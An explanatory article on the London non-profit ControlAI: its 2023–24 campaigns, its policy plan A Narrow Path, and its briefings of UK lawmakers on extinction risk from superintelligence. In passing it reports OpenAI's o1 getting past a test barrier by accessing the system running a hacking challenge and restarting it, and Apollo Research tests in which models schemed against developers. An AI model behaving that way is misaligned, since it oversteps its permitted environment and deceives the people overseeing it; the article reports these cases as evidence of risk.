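# How ControlAI's campaign to win UK parliamentarians' backing against superintelligence began, and its strategy

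## ControlAI's first campaigns, 2023 to mid-2024

ControlAI is a London-based non-profit that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Since November 2024 its staff have met UK lawmakers one at a time, explained why they think such AI could cause human extinction, and asked each to support a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By August 2026 more than 125 had agreed, according to ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*.

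Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. ControlAI uses the term for systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Nobody has built such a system yet, and ControlAI argues that nobody would know how to control one. It relies for authority on a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. The signatories, who included prominent AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy behind the UK campaign, wrote in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) that he shares this statement with lawmakers more than any other evidence. He also conceded that it is getting old and that the people involved have been less explicit since.

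ControlAI's count of "lawmakers" combines members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so the total doesn't show how many Commons votes it represents. The Commons has 650 elected Members of Parliament (MPs), and a government needs the support of a majority of them. Members of the Lords, known as peers, are mostly appointed. They can revise and delay bills but rarely stop them. The devolved legislatures have powers over matters such as health and education.

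Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023 and still runs it. He had worked on policy at Conjecture, an AI company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Alfour started in March 2022, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*. The two jobs overlapped, and his first paper for ControlAI lists both affiliations. He was already writing about extinction for the public, and cites a 2023 op-ed in TIME in which he called for strong international coordination to prevent it. ControlAI is now a private company limited by guarantee in the UK, with a separate non-profit in the United States, according to its *About Us* page. In its first weeks, it was a much smaller campaign aimed at one meeting.

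### Responsible Scaling Policies and the Bletchley summit

That meeting was the AI Safety Summit, which Rishi Sunak's government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 for about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. ControlAI wanted to stop it from endorsing Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs), in which a company voluntarily commits to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to add safeguards as the models reach set levels. Anthropic had adopted one, and ARC Evaluations, an organisation that tests AI models, was promoting the idea. The British government was interested too. It had asked the leading developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas, and *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* noted at the time that the first was "responsible capability scaling".

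Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, objected mainly to where these policies put the burden of proof. In other high-risk industries, companies have to show that their plans are safe. Under an RSP, he argued, development continues until testers show that a model is already dangerous, which is too late if the danger is extinction. He also distrusted the tests, since nobody had a complete list of dangerous capabilities or a reliable way to measure them. Companies could choose their own level of acceptable risk and could set their commitments aside if they judged a competitor to be more reckless. They did not have to say in advance what they would do if they found that a model was dangerous. Anthropic admitted that it did not yet know what safeguards its more advanced systems would need.

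He proposed replacing RSPs with a global cap on the computing power used to train any one system. The cap would be 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which he said was around the size of ChatGPT. Only one international laboratory could exceed it. Companies working between a lower danger threshold and the cap would first have to present evidence of safety. He did not expect one summit to achieve all this, and he set out in advance how to grade the result. The summit would be "adequate" if participants acknowledged that continued development of the most advanced AI posed an extinction risk and agreed in principle to limit it, and "insufficient" if they endorsed voluntary measures and left companies to govern themselves.

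ControlAI's public campaign was blunter. It hired a truck with a video screen to circle Parliament Square. The screen showed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent, and Sam Altman of OpenAI describing the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". The back of the truck carried the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a group with a few billboards of its own in London, told its supporters that ControlAI's effort there was bigger.

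ControlAI also commissioned a YouGov poll of British voters, carried out on 18 and 19 October. In ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), the group reported these results:

| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on deepfakes | 86% | 5% |
| Global watchdog to regulate AI | 78% | 8% |
| Policy should prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities | 74% | not given |
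| Companies must register large training runs | 74% | 8% |
| International treaty banning smarter-than-human AI | 60% | not given |
| Slowing the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% |

Support crossed party lines and the Brexit divide. But voters backed every regulation the poll asked about, including quite technical ones, so the figures are better evidence of a general mood than of considered support for any one measure. Miotti's paper gives 82 per cent support for slowing AI down in a passage that discusses British and American polling together, but the British figure was 57 per cent.

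The first criticism came from people who shared the group's worries. The campaign's website named nobody until after 18 October. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community argues, an employee of Christiano's organisation objected that people trying to change policy should say who they are, especially if they attack individuals. The critic, who declared the conflict of interest, thought a colour-distorted video of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resembled a political attack ad, and saw the truck as an attack on Christiano. Others disagreed. One found the quotations accurate and the video fair, but worried that passers-by would think the men on the screen agreed with the rest of ControlAI's case. Another defended anonymous political speech, saying it protects people from unfair blowback. ControlAI then added Miotti's name to the site as director, along with his job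 at Conjecture, and the *Guardian* reported that Leahy was also among those responsible. This resolved the complaint about anonymity, but the disagreement over tone, a matter of taste, was never settled.

In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI claims that it made AI a front-page topic in Britain, reversed the endorsement of scaling policies, and kept any such endorsement out of the summit's communiqué. It also claims as a result a speech in which Sunak recognised AI as a major extinction risk.

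The claim about the communiqué is correct as worded. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* did not endorse RSPs, but it did encourage developers to be open about "their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities", and such plans make up much of an RSP.

ControlAI's word "reversed" is harder to defend. Seven companies published safety policies on 27 October, and a minister later told the UK Parliament that the government had encouraged them to. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants pressed all frontier developers to develop and publish more such policies. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a roundtable on scaling responsibly. Its summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), credits companies with "significant progress",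 mentions scaling policies by name, and says the work should be finished in months. It also calls company policies "just the baseline" and no substitute for regulation, which is closer to ControlAI's position. As further evidence of a reversal, ControlAI says Sunak refused to use the term when asked, but it gives no date or transcript.

Sunak spoke about AI risk on 26 October and quoted the extinction statement, but he also told his audience that this was not something to lose sleep over yet. There is no way to show that a campaign a few weeks old put the subject in his speech, and there is good reason to think it was already on his agenda. Ian Hogarth, the chair of the government's AI taskforce, had warned earlier that year of "God-like AI" that could lead to the destruction of the human race; Miotti's paper quotes him at length. The front pages may not have been the campaign's doing either,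 since a summit of world leaders was going to get coverage anyway.

By Miotti's own grading, the summit was closer to "insufficient" than "adequate". Participants discussed making developers prove a model safe before release, and one roundtable raised a possible pause in some frontier development, but the government listed the proof of safety among ideas for later meetings. *On the UK Summit*, a LessWrong post written soon afterwards, complained that the Declaration neglected existential risk but called the companies' safety policies "an excellent development", because outsiders could now compare them and governments could turn the good parts into law. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds, closely following the RSP model. If ControlAI delayed an international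 endorsement, the delay was about six months.

### The EU AI Act

The second campaign ran through November and December 2023, as negotiators in Brussels were finishing the EU's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy wanted to exempt foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build their products, from binding rules. ControlAI demanded that the Act cover them. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* argued that an exemption would leave the most powerful AI unregulated and push the whole legal burden onto small firms, which would be held responsible for harms caused by models they had not made. The argument about small firms could appeal to people with no interest in extinction risk.

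ControlAI says that it drew press and public attention to the attempt and "defeated" the exemption. The exemption did fail, as negotiators agreed a text in early December that put special duties on the largest models. The rules on general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025, as the law firm King & Spalding's *EU & UK AI Round-up* (2025) confirms. But ControlAI points to no negotiator, vote or clause that its campaign changed, and the European Parliament had its own reasons to hold out against three national governments.

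### Deepfakes

From December 2023 to June 2024 ControlAI campaigned for a ban on deepfakes, which it defined as AI-generated voices, images or videos, made without consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real. Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, described a supply chain that starts with a handful of companies and ends with billions of potential users, and argued that punishing only the users would never work. They proposed making it a crime to create or spread a deepfake and, more unusually, holding companies liable for negligence if they develop the models, offer them to the public or rent out the computing power. Each company would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps, much as banks must check their customers to prevent money laundering. British law did not go this far. The Online Safety Act put duties on social media companies but none on model developers,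 and a criminal justice bill then before Parliament might have required prosecutors to prove intent.

One of Miotti and Wasil's examples was a set of calls that New Hampshire voters received in January 2024, in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them to save their vote for November. Existing law might apply to whoever made the recording. Under the plan, a company that had supplied the voice model without monitoring its users would be liable too, and people could use such models only through an online service whose owner could cut them off. They could no longer download an image or voice model and run it at home, whatever they used it for. That is a large change to make for deepfakes alone, but Miotti and Wasil were open about having wider aims. They called deepfakes one of the first clear cases of improving AI threatening society, hoped the law would leave guardrails in place for later threats,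 and referred readers to their papers on extinction risk and a compute cap.

Some people in AI safety disliked the campaign for this reason. In 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called it misleading, said it relied on cherry-picked statistics, and guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith, mainly to slow AI down. Alfour answered that a page for the general public is bound to be simpler than the report behind it, and asked Habryka to say where ControlAI had exaggerated. Miotti, replying to a broader charge of deception, listed public statements about extinction that he and his colleagues had made since 2023. The list shows that they never hid the larger worry, but not that a legislator who signed up to ban deepfakes had heard of it. Habryka had a point about the statistics, since the paper's most dramatic figure, a 3,000 per cent rise in deepfake fraud in a year, comes from Onfido,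 a company that sells identity checks.

The results ControlAI lists for its deepfakes campaign are easier to count than those of the earlier campaigns. *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports public support from 64 UK legislators, drawn from both Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures. It also lists a motion in the Scottish Parliament that mentioned ControlAI by name, a coalition of organisations mostly from outside the AI risk world, and draft bills for the UK and the United States. The list includes no law, but ControlAI had learned that it could get dozens of legislators to publicly support a policy of its own.

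### From single events to private meetings

Alfour wrote in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that these campaigns were short-lived and mixed extinction with many other subjects, and that ControlAI ran them to "get things going funding-wise". The money for sustained work on superintelligence came afterwards. ControlAI first spent it on what he calls the traditional methods of policy work, and could not tell how much it was affecting events.

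In late 2024, soon after publishing a policy plan called *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI changed its approach. It had been putting public pressure on decision-makers in Bletchley or Brussels, but the pressure ended when each deadline passed. Now its staff asked lawmakers, one after another, for private meetings and told them directly about extinction risk. The meetings did not depend on an upcoming summit or vote, and each lawmaker either agreed to support the campaign or did not, so the group could now count its supporters. The work also did not require well-connected people. According to Miotti, the staff who began it had no insider networks and at most a few years' experience in policy.

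## A Narrow Path and the choice of Westminster

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. Miotti wrote it with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport for policymakers in any country. They said they wrote it because they had found no other plan that tried to address all of the extinction risk from AI.

*A Narrow Path* is about what governments would have to do if superintelligence really did threaten everyone's life. Miotti thought companies could build it within three to fifteen years, a range he explained in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that also works on AI risk. Three years was close to an estimate Sam Altman had recently given, and fifteen allowed for the possibility that making models larger would stop improving them as much. Miotti did not think the exact date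 mattered much, since even fifteen years would give governments little time. He was more worried that developers could not predict what a new model would be able to do. They know that more computing power will produce a more capable model, but they cannot calculate its abilities in advance, as an engineer can calculate how much traffic a bridge will bear. They may still be discovering what it can do a year after testing it.

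One LessWrong reader checked the footnotes in the introduction to A Narrow Path and judged that about half the claims had proper support. The paper cited a March 2023 magazine article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test as evidence that people can create AI to rival humanity. The reader thought this claim was probably true anyway, and found better evidence for the more important claim that leading scientists and company heads had acknowledged the risk.

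### What the plan would forbid

The plan has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, governments would set up international institutions to keep these limits in place despite rivalry between countries. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers would develop a science of intelligence and use it to build "transformative AI", which could automate much human work but would stay under human control.

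Miotti said that choosing a specific number of years had forced the group to check whether its measures, taken together, would hold that long. He settled on 20 because governments are slow to create institutions, and he knew people who thought even that was too short. Other AI development would continue in the meantime, and he expected it to automate most labour even without superintelligence.

Two of Phase 0's four conditions are that AIs must not improve other AIs and must not be able to break out of the environment their developers run them in. Either ability would let a system escape any other limits people had placed on it. Miotti pointed to an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2024, when its o1 model was tested on a broken hacking challenge with no working solution. Although the model never left the server, it got past one barrier by gaining access to the system running the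 challenge. It then started a new copy of the challenge and solved that instead.

The third condition rules out "unbounded" AIs, meaning systems whose developers cannot say in advance what the systems will be unable to do. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts only the structure of proteins, so it would pass easily. A general chatbot could pass too if its developer could show, for example, that it had learned no chemistry and so could not help anyone make a chemical weapon. Finally, a licensing system would limit how generally intelligent any AI could become.

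The ban on AIs improving AIs needed careful drafting, since programmers use software to improve software all the time. Miotti and his colleagues coined the term "found systems" for AIs, such as ChatGPT, that developers arrive at through mathematical optimisation rather than write line by line. The ban would apply only when one found system improves another. If GPT-4 considerably helped develop GPT-5, that would be illegal. OpenAI's staff could still use AI to transcribe their meetings, and Nvidia could still use it to design chips.

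The ban is hard to apply when an engineer asks a language model for code and then uses that code to improve the next model. Miotti said such cases fall on a spectrum, with the danger growing as people hand more of the work to the model, and he left the edge cases to the courts. He also acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work. The ban would therefore have changed how the leading companies worked from its first day.

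A national regulator would enforce all this. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a later brief that any country could use, the regulator can revoke a company's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. These powers apply to forbidden behaviour in a model of any size. Above certain thresholds, which the brief gives in floating-point operations (FLOP), companies would also need licences:

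| Licence | Who needs it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers using more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model | Detailed plans to reduce risk, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second | Track the hardware and know who the customers are |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Keep changes within the safety rules, with automatic approval if capabilities barely improve |

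A data centre just small enough to avoid a compute licence would have to run continuously for more than three years to reach the training threshold (10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> seconds). Miotti wanted such delays and compared them to "breakout time" in nuclear arms control, the time a cheating country would need to build a bomb.

The training threshold, which a licensed company could exceed, is ten times the cap that Miotti had proposed before the Bletchley summit. The brief would also forbid any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. This is stricter than ControlAI's usual definition of superintelligence suggests, because a system could reach that level long before it was more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

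### Objections to the plan

One LessWrong reader thought the ban on AIs improving AIs would add little safety and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to help. Miotti's group answered that the definition of found systems excluded most software. The reader replied that it still seemed to cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. It does, but the ban would restrict only the use of those systems to improve AIs, which most ChatGPT users don't do. The ban would mainly affect AI companies, which would have good reason to fight it.

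Another reader thought the main weakness was the reliance on computing power. Researchers keep finding ways to get better results from the same hardware, and an inspector watching large data centres will not notice a better algorithm. Miotti agreed that computing power was only a proxy. OpenAI's o1 had just improved on earlier models partly by doing more computation while answering, which a limit on training does not capture. As a fallback, he proposed that the regulator treat an AI as having crossed the threshold if it outperformed human remote workers at their jobs, however little computing power its developer had used. That would close the loophole, but it depends on a test that governments had not yet developed.

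The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked whether a system able to stop anyone on Earth from building superintelligence would be authoritarian. Miotti replied that governments already stop people from building nuclear weapons in their back gardens, and few people object. He thought delay was the bigger threat to privacy, because governments could police a few data centres without looking into anyone's home but would need far more surveillance once dangerous AI had spread.

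Miotti was fairly confident that compliance could be verified. Inspectors could find and monitor large data centres because they are expensive, use a lot of energy and depend on chips that only a few companies make. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and others were working on chips that could report whether a training run had a valid licence. A country might try to hide a large run by splitting it among a hundred sites. Miotti said that slow connections between the sites would make this inefficient, and that sanctions would have to deter any remaining attempts.

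International enforcement was harder. When Docker asked how the United States and China would ever agree, Miotti cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as well as the Biological Weapons Convention and the bans on human cloning. He argued that without cooperation one country would eventually have to force the others to stop, at the risk of nuclear war. His examples show that rivals can sign such agreements, but rivals don't always keep them. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention, which has no inspectors.

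In 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, which organises AI safety research contests, invited people to look for flaws in the plan. *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025) found vague definitions, an inequitable licensing system and too few incentives for states to sign. Another critic considered how the treaty would work in China. Miotti and his colleagues wanted regulators to be independent of politicians, which is unrealistic under one-party rule. Local officials might protect an AI company that brought them growth and prestige, as officials in Hebei and Shandong had under-reported air pollution to protect their industries. China would also have less reason to comply once it could make its own advanced chips. The critic did not think these problems were fatal, and suggested learning from China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators sit under Party-led ministries but international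 inspectors still visit.

The plan did offer states one large incentive. An international laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would do more advanced research than any private company could and share the results with member countries after proving them safe. Docker wondered why a country like Nigeria would rely on this, since a useful discovery can also be a dangerous one. Miotti conceded that some results might go only to member governments. Nigeria would have to trust the laboratory to decide which results to restrict.

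### From a treaty to national laws

Most of *A Narrow Path* is about what governments should do once they have decided to act. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that when major governments decide to do something, it gets done, and that the decision was the main thing. The plan includes little about how governments would reach that decision.

ControlAI chose to seek national laws first. Its *How to Help* describes the group's work as two steps, designing the policies and then convincing policymakers in key countries to adopt them. *A Narrow Path* had covered the first step. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the strategy ControlAI published in March 2025, argues that every country that commits to act makes a global restriction more likely.

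In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Miotti argues that countries will not spend money and diplomatic effort on an agreement until their leaders understand the risk, and that hardly any leaders did. Once enough of them understood it, he argues, they could ban superintelligence at home and form a coalition that would use inspections and sanctions to enforce the ban more widely. Alfour similarly thought, as he writes in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, that most politicians had never heard of the danger, while other policy groups behaved as if politicians knew about it and needed persuading.

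The first country to adopt a ban would put itself at a disadvantage without stopping companies elsewhere. Miotti had made a similar point when he argued against letting powerful AI spread, saying that a country that limits its own development while others rush ahead will start to ask why it bothers. A coalition could solve this problem if its members had enough control over chips or markets to make sanctions effective. Britain has little control over either. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, so a British ban would matter mainly as an example to other countries.

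### Why the UK came first

ControlAI does not appear to have explained in full why it started with Britain. It calls the UK a "pilot campaign" in *The Direct Institutional Plan* and a "proof of concept" in its impact report, so it evidently wanted to test the method in one country before using it elsewhere. That does not explain why it chose Britain over, for example, Canada or Germany. ControlAI gives no reason for the choice on its page about its UK work either.

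Leticia García Martínez, who leads the briefings, comes closest to explaining why ControlAI chose Westminster. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she was delighted to see superintelligence discussed in "the parliament of one of the most powerful countries in the world". But she was writing in 2026, about how far the campaign had come. She held her first briefings with UK parliamentarians in September 2024, a month before *A Narrow Path* came out, and the systematic effort began that November. ControlAI therefore did not wait until its plan was finished to look for somewhere to try it.

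Any further explanation has to be inferred from the circumstances. The simplest is that ControlAI was already in London and could reach Parliament without opening another office. It also knew which legislators had supported its deepfakes campaign, though its staff still had no insider contacts in Parliament.

The campaign was also well timed, because Labour had won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim but did not include an AI bill. ControlAI could therefore ask parliamentarians to support something the government had already promised. Its campaign statement ends by calling on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". *A Narrow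 Path* asks for much more, including a ban on superintelligence, which Labour had never promised.

The government kept delaying the bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within the next year. Early in 2025 ministers postponed the bill, reportedly to align with the Trump administration, and that summer they delayed again in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. They had still not introduced one by December 2025. These delays came after ControlAI had begun its briefings, so they cannot explain why it chose Britain, but they did let the campaign keep making the same request. ControlAI also drafted its own bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported.

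Britain also had an organisation that could become the regulator. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 of the most capable systems in its first two years. It has no power to compel companies. Other countries had copied it, and ControlAI considers such institutes natural candidates for the powers it wants regulators to have.

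The institute's research offered parliamentarians some support for ControlAI's concern from a source other than ControlAI. A House of Lords Library briefing cites the institute's finding that AI was improving at some of the skills it would need to evade human control. It also notes that experts agreed no existing system could do so.

Parliamentarians have little help with research. García Martínez says their teams often have only two to five people, who must cover every subject that comes up and have no time to look for technical papers. A single meeting could therefore add a lot to what a lawmaker knew about superintelligence. ControlAI might have had more trouble getting attention in Washington, where Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to figures she quotes. But a small office is also less able to check what visitors tell it, whether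 they are ControlAI staff or company lobbyists.

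## Launching the campaign and briefing lawmakers

ControlAI and its allies give several dates for the start of the UK campaign, because it started in stages. García Martínez asked lawmakers to support a statement at her first briefings in September 2024. ControlAI dates its systematic briefings from November, when the team set out to reach as many parliamentarians as it could. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* counts results from December. That month, ControlAI also began contacting lawmakers it had no connection with, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found.

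The campaign went public on 6 February 2025. Perrigo (2025) reported in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* that 16 lawmakers from both major parties had signed the statement. World leaders and technology executives were due to meet in Paris the following week to discuss AI, so editors had a reason to be interested.

How fast the campaign appears to have grown depends on the start date. Lgonza and the co-author count 125 signatures in the 16 months to 5 May 2026, or about 94 a year. Counting from the first briefings in September 2024 makes the period 20 months and the rate 75 a year. The longer period includes what García Martínez calls the most difficult part, when no lawmaker could point to a colleague who had already signed.

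### The campaign statement

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has four sentences. The first refers to the 2023 extinction statement and reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads think "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". On this point, a politician who signs agrees only that these people said it. Lgonza and the co-author describe the signatories as "recognising AI extinction risk", which goes slightly further than the text.

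The next two sentences contrast specialised AI systems, such as those used in science and medicine, which "boost growth, innovation, and public services", with superintelligent ones, which "would compromise national and global security". This distinction allowed lawmakers to support the campaign without seeming hostile to technology. That was useful in early 2025 because the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had just promised to have AI "mainlined into the veins" of the nation.

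The sentence about security is the strongest of the four, because the lawmakers make the claim themselves instead of reporting what experts think. ControlAI is therefore justified in saying that its supporters recognise superintelligence as a security threat.

But the statement defines neither specialised AI nor superintelligence. ChatGPT fits in neither group, since it is neither specialised nor more intelligent than humanity. One LessWrong reader, commenting on *What We Learned from Briefing 140 Lawmakers on the Threat*, found the statement wordy and thought people could easily miss the contrast between the two. Perrigo may have thought so too, since he added "by contrast" in brackets when he quoted the passage. The reader also asked whether a specialised AI isn't already superintelligent at its own job.

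The statement's last sentence calls on the UK to introduce the binding regulation that Labour had promised. It does not call for a ban on superintelligence, so lawmakers could sign the statement without supporting one, although ControlAI was open about wanting a ban. The sentence also doesn't specify who would regulate, which systems the rules would cover or what companies would have to do. ControlAI had detailed answers to all three questions. In replies to readers on LessWrong in 2025, García Martínez (posting as leticiagarcia) listed an independent regulator, the three licences from ControlAI's policy brief and a power to prohibit superintelligence.

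Signatories can also want things ControlAI did not ask for. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who supports the campaign, spoke to Ahmed (2026) for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* She wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat and put guardrails in place, but also wanted "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI.

ControlAI made its more demanding requests separately. Its website invites parliamentarians to champion a "surgical" bill on the most advanced AI. ControlAI drafted this bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. The bill to prevent superintelligence that Pinsent Masons described came in 2026. García Martínez says that the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that she could talk more directly about prohibition once lawmakers understood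 the problem.

### Why ControlAI kept the word "extinction"

When ControlAI first showed the statement to several staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez found this discouraging and sometimes believed them. She kept the word because leading experts describe the risk that way, and she didn't think she knew better than them. She was also wary of relying on a handful of opinions. She says she will change a minor point on limited evidence, but wants much more before giving up a central message.

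The 16 signatures at the launch showed that the staffers and MPs were wrong, but the word may still have put off some potential signatories. ControlAI had no second version to compare, so nobody can tell whether a milder text would have attracted more signatures, or whether the extra signatures would have been worth having.

The word "extinction" seems to work less well on the general public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a trial of 3,467 British adults that the Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the trial then measured how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, with 14 points on an index where environmental harm scored 100. The post argues that campaigners should lead with more immediate harms, but accepts that extinction risk had persuaded more than a hundred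 parliamentarians.

These results are compatible. People in the trial read a text, whereas a lawmaker at a briefing can question two people about it for 45 minutes. The lawmakers had also agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more open to the subject than a random sample of adults.

### The January 2025 poll

ControlAI launched the statement alongside a poll that it had commissioned from YouGov. The pollster questioned 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) includes these figures:

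| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Safety rules for AI development, including proof of safety before release | 87% |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by the AI Safety Institute | 82% |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76% |
| Ban on AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| Making the AI Safety Institute a regulator | 74% |
| Licences for AI development | 71% |
| Ban on AI that can improve itself | 63% |
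| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

The ban on smarter-than-human AI, the proposal closest to ControlAI's main goal, had the least support of the eight. The group's earlier poll, in October 2023, had also found 60 per cent in favour of an international treaty banning such AI. The questions were different, but there is no sign that fifteen months of rapid AI progress had made a ban more popular.

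As in 2023, respondents backed every rule on the list, and ControlAI's summary gives only the percentages in favour. In one question, as ControlAI describes it, people chose between the current unregulated approach and a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". Few people would pick the unregulated approach over that. The poll is good evidence that voters would not punish an MP for supporting AI regulation, but weaker evidence that they would reward an MP for it.

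ControlAI gave the results to TIME as an exclusive. Perrigo's article mostly covered public opinion, with the lawmakers' statement further down. In the article, Miotti used the poll to accuse the government of "sidelining" its promises for the sake of growth. He said Britain could avoid sweeping rules like the EU's and regulate only the most powerful models.

The poll also helped in private meetings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez explains that parliamentarians are more likely to take up an issue if they think their constituents care about it. She brought newspaper articles to meetings for the same reason, and lawmakers often asked to keep them.

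### From cold email to signature

García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI. This worked, but slowly, so she also wrote to others who had shown no interest, and more of them agreed to meet her than she expected. If a lawmaker didn't reply, she assumed her message had been lost in a crowded inbox and wrote again. She says that nobody got angry and some people thanked her for persisting.

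She recommends searching Hansard, the official record of Parliament, before a meeting for anything the lawmaker has said about AI. Two ControlAI staff usually attend. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, peers 35 per cent and members of the devolved legislatures 22 per cent.

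She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the lawmakers she met in the first months were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually because they had tried ChatGPT for something simple, such as help with a speech. They liked being able to ask "silly questions". Several told her that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

She opens by handing over the 2023 statement and its list of signatories, and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. If she began by saying that AI could cause human extinction, the lawmaker would ask how, and she would have to prove it on her own authority, which she thinks would not be enough. Some lawmakers are surprised, even uncomfortable, to see that the people building the technology signed too. She tells them that she felt the same and wondered what was behind the concern.

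She then explains how developers make AI, which she sums up as "grown, not built". They train a neural network on huge amounts of data instead of programming its behaviour, so they mostly can't tell how it works. She quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who guessed that researchers understood perhaps 3 per cent of how these systems work. Lawmakers often assume that if an AI deceives someone, an engineer must have programmed it to. Until she corrects this, stories about AI resisting its developers make little sense to them.

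Then she can describe experiments. She often used a 2024 study by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, because *The Times* had covered it and it showed leading models scheming against their developers in tests. She avoids jargon and keeps the argument short so that supportive lawmakers will remember it when they have to defend the campaign to colleagues and constituents.

Like Miotti before the Bletchley summit, she argues that regulation should require AI developers to prove that their systems are safe, as companies in other dangerous industries must. Her examples are bridges, new medicines and aircraft. Anyone who disagrees has to argue either that the other industries' standards are excessive or that AI is different.

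AI is different in at least one way, because nobody has an agreed test for whether a superintelligent system would stay under control. A rule requiring proof of safety would work as a ban until someone invented one. Miotti made a similar point to TIME, saying that nobody should pursue these systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe". Such a rule would bring the regulation lawmakers backed closer to the prohibition ControlAI wanted, but the statement doesn't mention it.

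García Martínez had answers ready for the objections she heard most:

| Objection | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Technology bosses exaggerate the danger to attract investment | Independent scientists agree with them, Hinton left Google to speak out, and some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to do the same |
| A company's board would stop a dangerous project | Do boards always prevent harm? |
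| Politicians couldn't even get suicide videos off the internet | That is why they should act before a technology is released |
| An AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme | It only has to work out that its developer's intended strategy is not the best way to reach its goals |
| What about China? | Racing to build something nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable |

Her reply about investment deals well with motives, which matter because only 9 per cent of the people YouGov questioned trusted technology bosses to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. But it leaves out the scientists who think the danger is remote, such as Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. A lawmaker who sees only the list of signatories could think experts agree more than they do. Her answer about China is the weakest, because it explains why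 a race would be bad for everyone but not what Britain should do if China carries on.

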